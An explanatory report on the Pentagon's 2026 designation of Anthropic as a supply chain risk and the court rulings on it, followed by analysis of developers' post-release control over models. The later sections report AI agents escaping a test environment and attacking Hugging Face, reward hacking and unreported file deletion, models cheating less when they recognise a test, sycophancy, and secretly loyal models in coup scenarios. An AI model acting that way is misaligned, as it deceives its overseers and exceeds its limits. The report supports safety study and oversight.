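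## When the Pentagon treated vendor control as a supply chain risk

The Pentagon tried to change its terms with Anthropic when it already depended on Claude and had less leverage than a buyer choosing among bidders. After the talks failed in February 2026, the Pentagon used two laws that Congress had written to protect government computer systems from sabotage. Two federal courts then reached opposite conclusions about whether a supplier's influence over its own product can count as a threat of sabotage.

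### The refused uses and the ultimatum

Anthropic had already gained its Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon did not identify any potential supply chain risk from the company before March 2, 2026.

Starting in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but would not permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might pick a target and launch a strike without a human decision.

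Both sides also argued in public. Amodei called for "bright red lines" on these subjects in a January essay, and news reports quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rejecting AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. This was hard to reconcile with his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, which implied that the company was essential rather than a danger to national security. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

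### Two posts, two designations, two lawsuits

President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, about an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no business working with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sews Army uniforms from using Claude for payroll. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on commercial activity.

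The formal justification came afterwards. Michael completed a four-page risk memorandum on March 2, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That same day, Anthropic received notice that it had been designated a supply chain risk. Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief to the appeals court that it did not receive one written determination, dated March 3, until March 19.

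On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks within 180 days, and to write the ban into its contracts with defense companies.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Hegseth had used two statutes, and Congress sends challenges under them to different courts. One lawsuit went to the federal district court in San Francisco and also challenged the two posts. The other went directly to the D.C. Circuit. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the actions challenged in her case, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

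The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). MeriTalk reported that after these rulings, contractors could not use Claude on defense contracts but could use it in their other business.

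### "An adversary" and "any person"

Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it feared that a global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

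| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage the system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage the product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| With what effect? | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product or the information on it |
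| What does it protect? | National security systems | Information technology that federal agencies use |
| What must the agency find? | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| What process must it follow? | Consult officials, and explain to congressional committees which milder measures it considered | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, which it may delay if national security urgently requires |
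| Which court reviews it? | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |

Suppose a vendor openly trains its model to refuse requests to select targets. To exclude the vendor under § 3252, the Pentagon would have to call it an adversary and its published policy a form of subversion. Section 4713 applies to any person, not just an adversary, so the issue would be whether training the model that way counts as "manipulating" it. In ordinary speech, that word can mean either neutral handling or underhand interference.

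### The district court's ruling for Anthropic

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim without a trial. She read § 3252 as a law about covert acts and hacking, not open disagreements over contract terms. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's hostility in the press showed the company might commit sabotage. Lin found no reasoning to connect the two, particularly since Anthropic could not access the deployed model and the negotiations had been cordial.

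She also found that the Pentagon had skipped the safeguards in the law. Hegseth stated that milder measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them. His six identical notices to congressional committees did not discuss milder measures either. The department's rules require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He explained that a reorganization had given his office responsibility for AI risks, but the department had not changed the rule.

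On free speech, Lin relied heavily on Michael's memorandum, which stated that the risk grew when Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government responded that it would have made the same assessment if Anthropic had refused the terms without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe this, because Anthropic had worked under similar limits for two years while the Pentagon praised it and cleared it for classified work. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it.

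She also found that the lack of warning violated the Constitution. She wrote that if the Pentagon had told Anthropic about its fears first, the company could easily have corrected the department's mistake about how Anthropic's technology works.

The government's later conduct also weakened its case. In April, Anthropic briefed several agencies on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency was starting to use it, according to news reports in the court record. The government offered no evidence explaining why it would work so closely with a suspected saboteur.

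Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded the president's powers, and she ruled for agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. Her decision also leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

### The poisoned update

By the summer, the government's case in San Francisco rested on changes Anthropic might make in the next version of its model. Government lawyers argued that the company could make them "preemptively and surreptitiously" to suit its own moral and policy views. The Pentagon might install the altered version without noticing, because a model's inner workings are opaque.

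This fear is reasonable on technical grounds, because auditors often fail to find planted behaviors. Lin pointed to the Pentagon's own tests of each Claude model and noted that the government had offered no evidence that those tests were inadequate. That was a fair way to decide the case, but it does not show that the tests would catch a skilled saboteur.

Her other answers are more persuasive. The Pentagon decides when to install a new version, so it had time to hear from Anthropic before acting. Many defense software vendors could also try to hide something in an update. The government argued only that it could no longer trust Anthropic, not that the company's technology made this easier.

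Open disagreement is weak evidence of secret sabotage, because a company that planned to sabotage its software would have had good reason to sign the Pentagon's terms and stay friendly with it. Lin also noted that the sabotage argument undercut the government's account of its motives. If Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, accepting Hegseth's terms on February 27 would not have removed the risk.

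### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the government

At the hearing on May 19, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on June 3. Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026) reports that Anthropic filed a second petition in case it needed to challenge that decision separately. The court combined the two petitions.

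After Lin ruled, the government told the appeals court that the ruling had no bearing on the case there. It argued that the designations were "distinct agency actions" under different statutes, in a filing quoted in MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

On September 25, Katsas, joined by Rao, ruled for the government. The D.C. Circuit's opinion relies on Anthropic's statement that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks. Katsas wrote that these restrictions had stopped work for government users more than once. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract barred Claude from a military operation then under way overseas. The Pentagon was therefore unsure whether the model "would perform as needed and intended".

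The majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, in words quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It did not need to find that Anthropic planned sabotage. The concern is the government's best point, because a unit whose model refuses a task during a battle suffers the same harm whether the developer acted from malice or conscience.

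Thayer's America First Policy Institute had argued along the same lines in the only outside brief supporting the government.

Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. In the majority's view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The department had notified the company promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the decision.

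Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to the administrative law blog Notice & Comment. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, she argued in her dissent that Anthropic "did fall within" the law's definition of a supply chain risk. That argument would support the majority, so the summary is probably missing the word "not".

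### How much the wording explains

The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" explains much of the split over the statutes. Lin could hold that a stubborn contractor is not an adversary, but the statute before the D.C. Circuit did not contain that word. Its broader verb, "manipulate," also helped the government because it can describe what a developer does whenever it trains a model to behave in a certain way, while "subvert" suggests working against the system's owner.

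Even so, § 4713 did not require the majority's reading. "Otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and judges often read a general phrase in light of the specific ones before it. Read that way, "manipulate" would cover hostile tampering but not openly stated safety limits. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when the law's legislative history points to other threats.

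The wording of the two laws cannot explain the disagreements over the facts and the Constitution. Both laws require the agency to find that milder measures are not reasonably available. Lin concluded that Hegseth had only recited the required language, while the D.C. Circuit found that he had not exceeded any limit in the 2018 act.

The courts also drew opposite conclusions from an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about an overseas operation. Lin stressed that the company had neither objected to the use nor tried to stop it. The D.C. Circuit saw the episode as a reason to doubt that Claude would be available when needed. Both readings are possible, because the Pentagon knew Anthropic had not objected to that operation but could not know whether it would object to a later one.

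The record gives each court some support on retaliation. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit, because he offered to drop the matter if Anthropic signed, even though Amodei had already criticized the government's position in public. The memorandum's complaints about the press and the breadth of the punishment support Lin's view. If the department only wanted a different contract term, it had no need to forbid its uniform suppliers to use Claude. But the two constitutional rulings are somewhat easier to reconcile than they first appear, because Lin was reviewing that ban and the angry posts, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion under § 4713.

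The courts also differed in how far they deferred to the Pentagon. Lin accepted that the government deserves deference on national security but still looked for evidence of a specific danger. The D.C. Circuit treated balancing the risks from a new technology as Hegseth's job.

### What the rulings mean for other suppliers

Under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon needs some basis for expecting covert sabotage before it can treat a supplier as a supply chain risk. The supplier's ability to hide something in an update is not enough. If the Pentagon only dislikes the supplier's terms, it can buy from someone else through ordinary procurement.

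The government objected that ordinary procurement would not keep Anthropic from serving as a subcontractor. This is a real problem, because Claude reached the Pentagon through other companies' platforms. Lin replied that Michael's memorandum never mentioned the problem, and that existing rules restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. But the rule she cited exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include the ordinary version of Claude.

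The D.C. Circuit's reasoning leaves suppliers much more exposed. An agency may exclude a supplier over limits in its product even if the supplier discloses them, builds them in with good intentions and helps to loosen them. The argument could apply to any AI developer, because they all shape their models through training. Civilian agencies can also use § 4713, as the Pentagon can.

OpenAI says it controls the filters on its classified Pentagon service. By the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, that control looks like a greater risk than anything Anthropic could do to a deployed copy of Claude Gov. The Pentagon agreed to the arrangement, and there is no sign that it plans to designate OpenAI a supply chain risk, but the company's protection against that depends largely on the department's continued approval.

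A supplier might respond by removing restrictions or by keeping quiet about them. Keeping quiet would make things worse for the customer, because a restriction is easier to test for when the supplier has explained it.

### What contractors did

Contractors reacted before any court had ruled. One Anthropic partner replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. In a brief that Lin quoted, technology trade associations described canceled contracts and a "compliance crisis" among members whose products already contained work done with Claude.

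Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government pointed to reports that the company's revenue had grown between April and June. Lin gave that growth little weight because her injunction was in force at the time. But the § 4713 designation was also in force, so most of the threatened damage would probably have come from the wider bans she had suspended.

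According to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors after the D.C. Circuit ruled to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, called the decision "troubling" and warned of uncertainty for contractors. A cautious company might drop Claude even from work the exclusion does not cover, because proving that none of it reached a defense product could cost more than switching.

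### Removing Claude

Civilian agencies removed Claude within days. Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the first week. The National Nuclear Security Administration went further and told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. Agencies that reached Claude over a network could easily cut the connection, but they still had to find another way to do the work.

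The Pentagon's 180-day period ended around September 1. Later that month, Michael said the move was about 90% complete, and officials expected all classified work to be off Claude by October. The move would then have taken about seven months, well within the range Defense One's sources had predicted in February.

The 90% figure does not measure how well people work with the replacements. Scientific American had expected retraining to take longer than the six months, and some of the disruption would appear only as slower work or missed errors, which perhaps nobody recorded.

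For most of 2026, the Pentagon was using a product that it had declared a risk to national security. This is hard to reconcile with a fear of imminent sabotage but more consistent with the argument about updates, since the copies already installed could not change and the department could refuse new ones. Removing Claude overnight from systems in use during a war might also have done more harm than leaving it there.

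### The petition for rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or before the full court. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary power over all contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The company warns that US businesses could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

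A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief supporting the petition. They included former director of national intelligence Avril Haines and former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. The officials pointed out that Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority over these cases, so its ruling applies nationwide, and argued that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*).

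The former officials also argued that the Pentagon had never explained why it should be able to carry out mass domestic surveillance, or how it could do so lawfully. That is a serious policy question, but it may not help Anthropic much in court, because the majority treated the company's refusal of an essential term as sufficient, regardless of the merits of the uses it refused.

The full D.C. Circuit rarely rehears a case, and a majority of its active judges must agree. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to take this one because it has overturned panel rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the full court is willing to step in, but predicting whether it will do so here would also require counting the cases it declined to rehear. The petition was still pending when Morse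 wrote on November 20. If the court refuses it, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

In California, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. The government was also expected to appeal the August ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Even if Lin's ruling survives appeal, it would not lift the § 4713 exclusion, which only the D.C. Circuit, the Supreme Court or the Pentagon can end.

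## What developers' control after release does for safety

The D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's influence over its models as a danger to the military. That influence can also protect customers, because a developer with access to a model after release can correct faults that nobody found beforehand, or withdraw the model before those faults do more harm.

### The safety argument and its assumptions

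Each step of this argument depends on conditions that may not hold for a particular customer.

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Some faults appear only in use | Tests before release miss faults that matter, and ordinary work brings them out |
| The developer sees these faults across many customers | Requests or complaints reach the developer, the customers' work is similar enough to share faults, and someone recognizes the problem |
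| The developer can correct or withdraw the model for everyone | It controls the running copies, has something better to install, and wants to act |

A developer with many customers can learn of a rare fault sooner than a single customer would. Suppose a fault affects one request in 100,000, and users report one case in 20. An army that makes 20,000 requests a month would run into the fault about once every five months and report it about once every eight years. A developer with 500 customers of that size would get about five reports a month.

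The advantage disappears if the fault appears only in one customer's work. A model that confuses friendly units with targets might never make a visible mistake for a bank or a law firm, so the other 499 customers would have no fault to report to the developer.

### How OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively agreeable, or sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

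The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The new model generally did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But none of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause the problem, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it and later called that decision "the wrong call".

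OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and it reached all users the next day. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports of the model praising delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on Tuesday that free users had the old version back and that paying users would have it later that day, according to The Decoder (2025). The reversal was completed about two days after OpenAI recognized the fault and about five days after the release began.

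OpenAI's correction is good evidence that a developer can fix a hosted model quickly. All the conditions for a quick correction were present, since the fault was conspicuous, millions of people could complain about it, and OpenAI had a better version ready. A rare error in military summaries would produce far fewer complaints, and the people affected might not notice it.

Because OpenAI controlled the model after release, the fault also reached all its users within two days. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones OpenAI wanted.

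A customer that tested each new version for a month would never have deployed the sycophantic model. But a customer that had already installed it as a static copy would have kept it until its own staff replaced it. Such a customer needs prompt warnings from the developer more than it needs the developer to have access to its copy.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would let concerns about a model's behavior block a release, even when the measurements look good. These changes should catch the same fault if it happens again, but the company acknowledged that its tests would not catch everything and that real use helps it find subtler problems.

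### Finding customers who misuse a model

A developer that hosts a model can also look for people who use it to do harm by comparing requests over time and across customers. For example, similar requests from several accounts may come from a single group.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports about accounts they have closed for misuse. These reports can show that a company found and stopped particular abuses, but they are a poor measure of how much abuse it prevents. A company cannot count the offenders it missed, and a rise in closed accounts may mean more misuse or better detection. Someone who loses an account can also open another or download an open-weight model that no one monitors.

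Military contracts may rule out this kind of monitoring. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often require "zero data retention", which means the company keeps no record of requests and answers. A filter could still block a request as it arrives, but the company could not later look for a pattern across several weeks. Catching criminals among commercial customers is therefore weak evidence that a developer could detect abuse by an army.

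### How much current models differ in cheating

Developers also use control after release to move customers to better-behaved models, so the value of that control depends on how much models differ in behavior. One useful measure is how often models engage in reward hacking, in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with some independence) satisfies an automated check without doing the task properly.

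In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's scoring program. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

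The security company Gray Swan tested 20 models for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it launched in December 2026. Each model worked through 25 scenarios repeatedly, and its score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

| Model | Company | Share of runs with cheating |
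|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In these tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, so a customer kept on Opus 5 would be using the agent that cheated more. The figures are uncertain (the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but a gap this large is a good reason to test the newer version promptly.

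Changing suppliers can matter more than changing versions. A customer that switched from Opus 5 to Grok 4.7 would replace an agent that cheated in about one in seven test runs with one that cheated in about half. The four open-weight models, which a customer could run without the developer's involvement, cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. Military versions may behave differently from the public ones that Gray Swan tested, so an armed force would have to repeat the tests on its own copies.

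New versions can also behave worse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside the limits of its task more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had turned off the filters meant to block such attacks, so the result shows what the model attempted, not what users of the hosted product would have experienced. A customer that received the weights without those filters would have had to build its own.

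A good score on cheating is also weak evidence about other hazards. Gray Swan separately measured resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. Google's newest models were among the most resistant. An intelligence staff whose agent reads captured documents might care more about prompt injection than about cheating.

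Some low scores may also depend on the model recognizing a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment on one task, which added a line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative. If the result holds more widely, customers should expect more cheating in the field than in tests that a model can recognize. But Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the added line, so it would still have been the better choice for that task.

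### What a customer's own monitoring could replace

Anthropic can neither see nor access the copies of Claude Gov deployed on the Pentagon's classified networks, so the Pentagon has to notice faults itself. If a copy became as sycophantic as GPT-4o did, the analysts whose theories it praised would have trouble noticing, because most people like to hear that they are right.

They would also lack the public complaints that alerted OpenAI. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents from public posts. A language model sorted the reports by type and severity and rated 121 as severe. Nobody has verified them, but such a collection can still alert a developer or another user to a common problem. People working with classified material can't post about it, and they may not be allowed to tell the vendor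 either.

A customer can replace much of the safety benefit of developers' control by keeping complete logs and reviewing them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes cases in which agents exceeded their instructions or deceived users. In five of these cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it. The operator of a static copy holds the logs, so it can do this monitoring without the developer, but it needs people or software to read the logs and someone with the authority to stop the agent.

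A customer can also reduce cheating through the standing instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. In four models, instructions against cheating increased it. Customers should therefore test such instructions on the model they use.

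When several AI agents work together, catching one agent's cheating may not stop others from copying it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents could see one another's work. When an agent saw a cheat that had been accepted, it cheated 94% of the time. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. A customer's monitoring system would therefore need to remove rejected work from the shared record as well as block it.

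Even with good monitoring, the customer sees only its own cases, so it learns about a rare fault later than a developer with hundreds of customers would. Finding the fault also does not give the customer the means to correct the model's weights.

### The developer as a check on government

A developer that cannot see how its model is used also cannot object when a government uses it to abuse its own citizens. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, a severe form of this danger.

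Even dictators depend on soldiers to carry weapons and officials to carry out orders, and enough refusals can stop a coup. In 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's policy article. An army of AI-controlled robots would not refuse orders unless someone had built it to do so. A head of state could press for systems that put the leader's orders above the law, particularly in wartime, when there is less scrutiny and more pressure to deploy quickly.

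A developer could restore part of this protection by training its models to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup. It could also write such limits into its contracts. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar favor contracts that give both the company and the government real bargaining power, including the power to veto especially dangerous deployments. A government can't change a contract alone, whereas a leader can often replace an official who objects.

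Past refusals by companies offer only modest support for this argument, because each customer had another supplier to turn to, though not necessarily one as good. Google withdrew from Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for using AI to find targets, after thousands of its employees protested in 2018, and Toh and Mullins recount that Palantir quickly took over the contract. When Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit, the unit reportedly planned to move to Amazon. The Pentagon has turned to OpenAI and other suppliers, but Toh and Mullins wrote in October 2026 that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. A public refusal can still inform voters and legislators. Forethought credits the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon with drawing Congress's attention to AI in weapons and surveillance.

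### The developer as a danger to government

Opponents argue that a private company should not hold such power over an armed force, even if it means no harm. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations with Anthropic, said that the military's rules could not be "in the hands of one private company". *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that once commercial models become part of military work, a supplier's own rules can limit what a state can do. A company's chief executive is also not accountable to voters, who can remove a defense secretary's political superiors.

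*AI-Enabled Coups* also supports this argument, since it counts the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to stage a coup. The main threat it identifies from them is "secret loyalty", in which a model appears to serve its customer while working for someone else. A chief executive might first replace staff with obedient AI systems, then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation could help design military systems that pass their tests and later turn against the government.

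A secretly loyal model would be more dangerous than one with a hidden trigger, because it could pursue the aims of whoever it was loyal to in situations no one had planned for. In April 2025, three researchers thought it would be very difficult to build one from a prominent model without anyone noticing, because it would take so much technical work. They expected this to become easier as AI took over AI research, because fewer people would be in a position to notice or object.

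The much simpler power to shut off AI systems could also help a coup. The paper notes that a few battalions have historically been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening. Someone who could shut off loyal units' systems for a day might help a small force take the capital without commanding any AI weapons. This person would not have to be the developer's chief executive. In May 2025, someone got around the review process at Grok's developer and changed Grok's instructions without authorization.

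An outsider could also break into the company. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack can give an attacker control of an automated force, whereas most other attacks can only disable it. The channel a developer uses to send urgent corrections would be an obvious target.

### Which danger is greater

There is little evidence on how likely such a coup is. The podcast notes for Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* give a 10% chance over 30 years, but this is a judgment about events with no direct precedent. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, though few were in stable democracies. The threat that Davidson and colleagues describe depends on AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, and on armed forces handing over much of their work to it.

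*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) considers it probably more plausible that people who already hold power would use AI to consolidate it, which would not require a group of AI systems to conspire on their behalf. On this view, the greater danger comes from the government in office, which strengthens the case for leaving some power to refuse outside it. But such a government can also pressure the developer, as the Pentagon did when it threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude. A leader could even install allies at an AI company in the name of preventing a coup. The developer might then be least able to refuse a government that is using AI to consolidate power, which is when its refusal would matter most.

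The two arguments conflict most directly over how easily a government can replace its supplier. A company's refusal restrains a government that depends on it and has no good alternative, but the same dependence gives the company power over the government. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that armed forces use AI from several independent providers, so that no single company's hidden loyalty could spread through all their systems. Having several providers makes a corporate coup harder, but it also makes each company's refusal easier to ignore, unless the others refuse too.

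The risk also depends on which power the developer keeps. Customers and legislators can examine and object to a limit that the developer announces before a sale. They have much less protection against a developer that can install new weights at any time without approval. But the same power lets a developer correct mistakes, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its GPT-4o update. A customer that insists on approving each version gets some protection against a hostile change, but also gets corrections more slowly.

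Public institutions could do some of the checking instead. Forethought proposes that agencies log their use of AI, treat the logs as federal records, and have software flag suspicious activity to a special court or a congressional committee. It also proposes expanding the Government Accountability Office's capacity to audit AI used for national security. These bodies have a better claim than a company to judge a government's conduct, but Forethought acknowledges that legislatures often lack the necessary access and technical capacity. They would still need a developer to correct a fault in a model's weights.

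## Ways to divide control between vendor and customer

Buyers have several options between letting the developer change a fielded system at will and shutting the developer out. Some of these are already common in other industries.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize updates to the AI in medical devices in advance. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its first application to sell a device. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new marketing application, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

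According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan must describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and install them, and assess their likely effects. MedPath explains that changes that follow the plan don't need a new 510(k) submission, the usual route to market for moderate-risk devices, or a supplement to the fuller approval that the riskiest devices require.

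Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new models of scanner. The plan would specify the test images and the lowest acceptable detection rate, and include an assessment of whether retraining could make the software worse on older scanners. The company can release a version that passes straight to hospitals. If it also wants the software to find tumors, it will normally have to go back to the FDA.

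An army could put a similar plan in a contract. It might approve in advance any retraining meant to stop a model from confusing friendly units with targets, as long as the new version passes the army's own tests on each type of report. The army would then do most of its review before anything goes wrong, and the vendor could deliver a correction as soon as it passes the tests.

The arrangement best suits narrow models such as brain-scan software, because retraining a language model for one task can make it worse at other tasks that the plan doesn't cover. The plan also won't cover a fault that nobody foresaw. If the vendor runs the tests, the customer depends on the vendor's honesty, so the customer should at least supply the test cases and keep them secret until the new version is finished.

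### Fixed versions and rollback

A customer can instead require the vendor to keep one version in place until the customer approves another. A static deployment works this way automatically, because the vendor cannot reach it. With a hosted model, only the contract prevents the vendor from switching versions, so the contract has to specify how long the old version will stay available, who can order a return to it and how quickly the vendor must comply. It should also cover the vendor's settings and the software that runs the weights.

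Keeping an old version available costs the vendor money because it has to reserve specialized chips for a model that few customers still use. The vendor will either charge for this or set an end date. A customer that needs two years of stability should negotiate for that before signing.

The customer can't safely roll back by restoring only the old weights, because the integrator may have adapted the rest of the system to the new model. The integrator should therefore save every part of the approved system as a set, and the customer should occasionally practice restoring that set.

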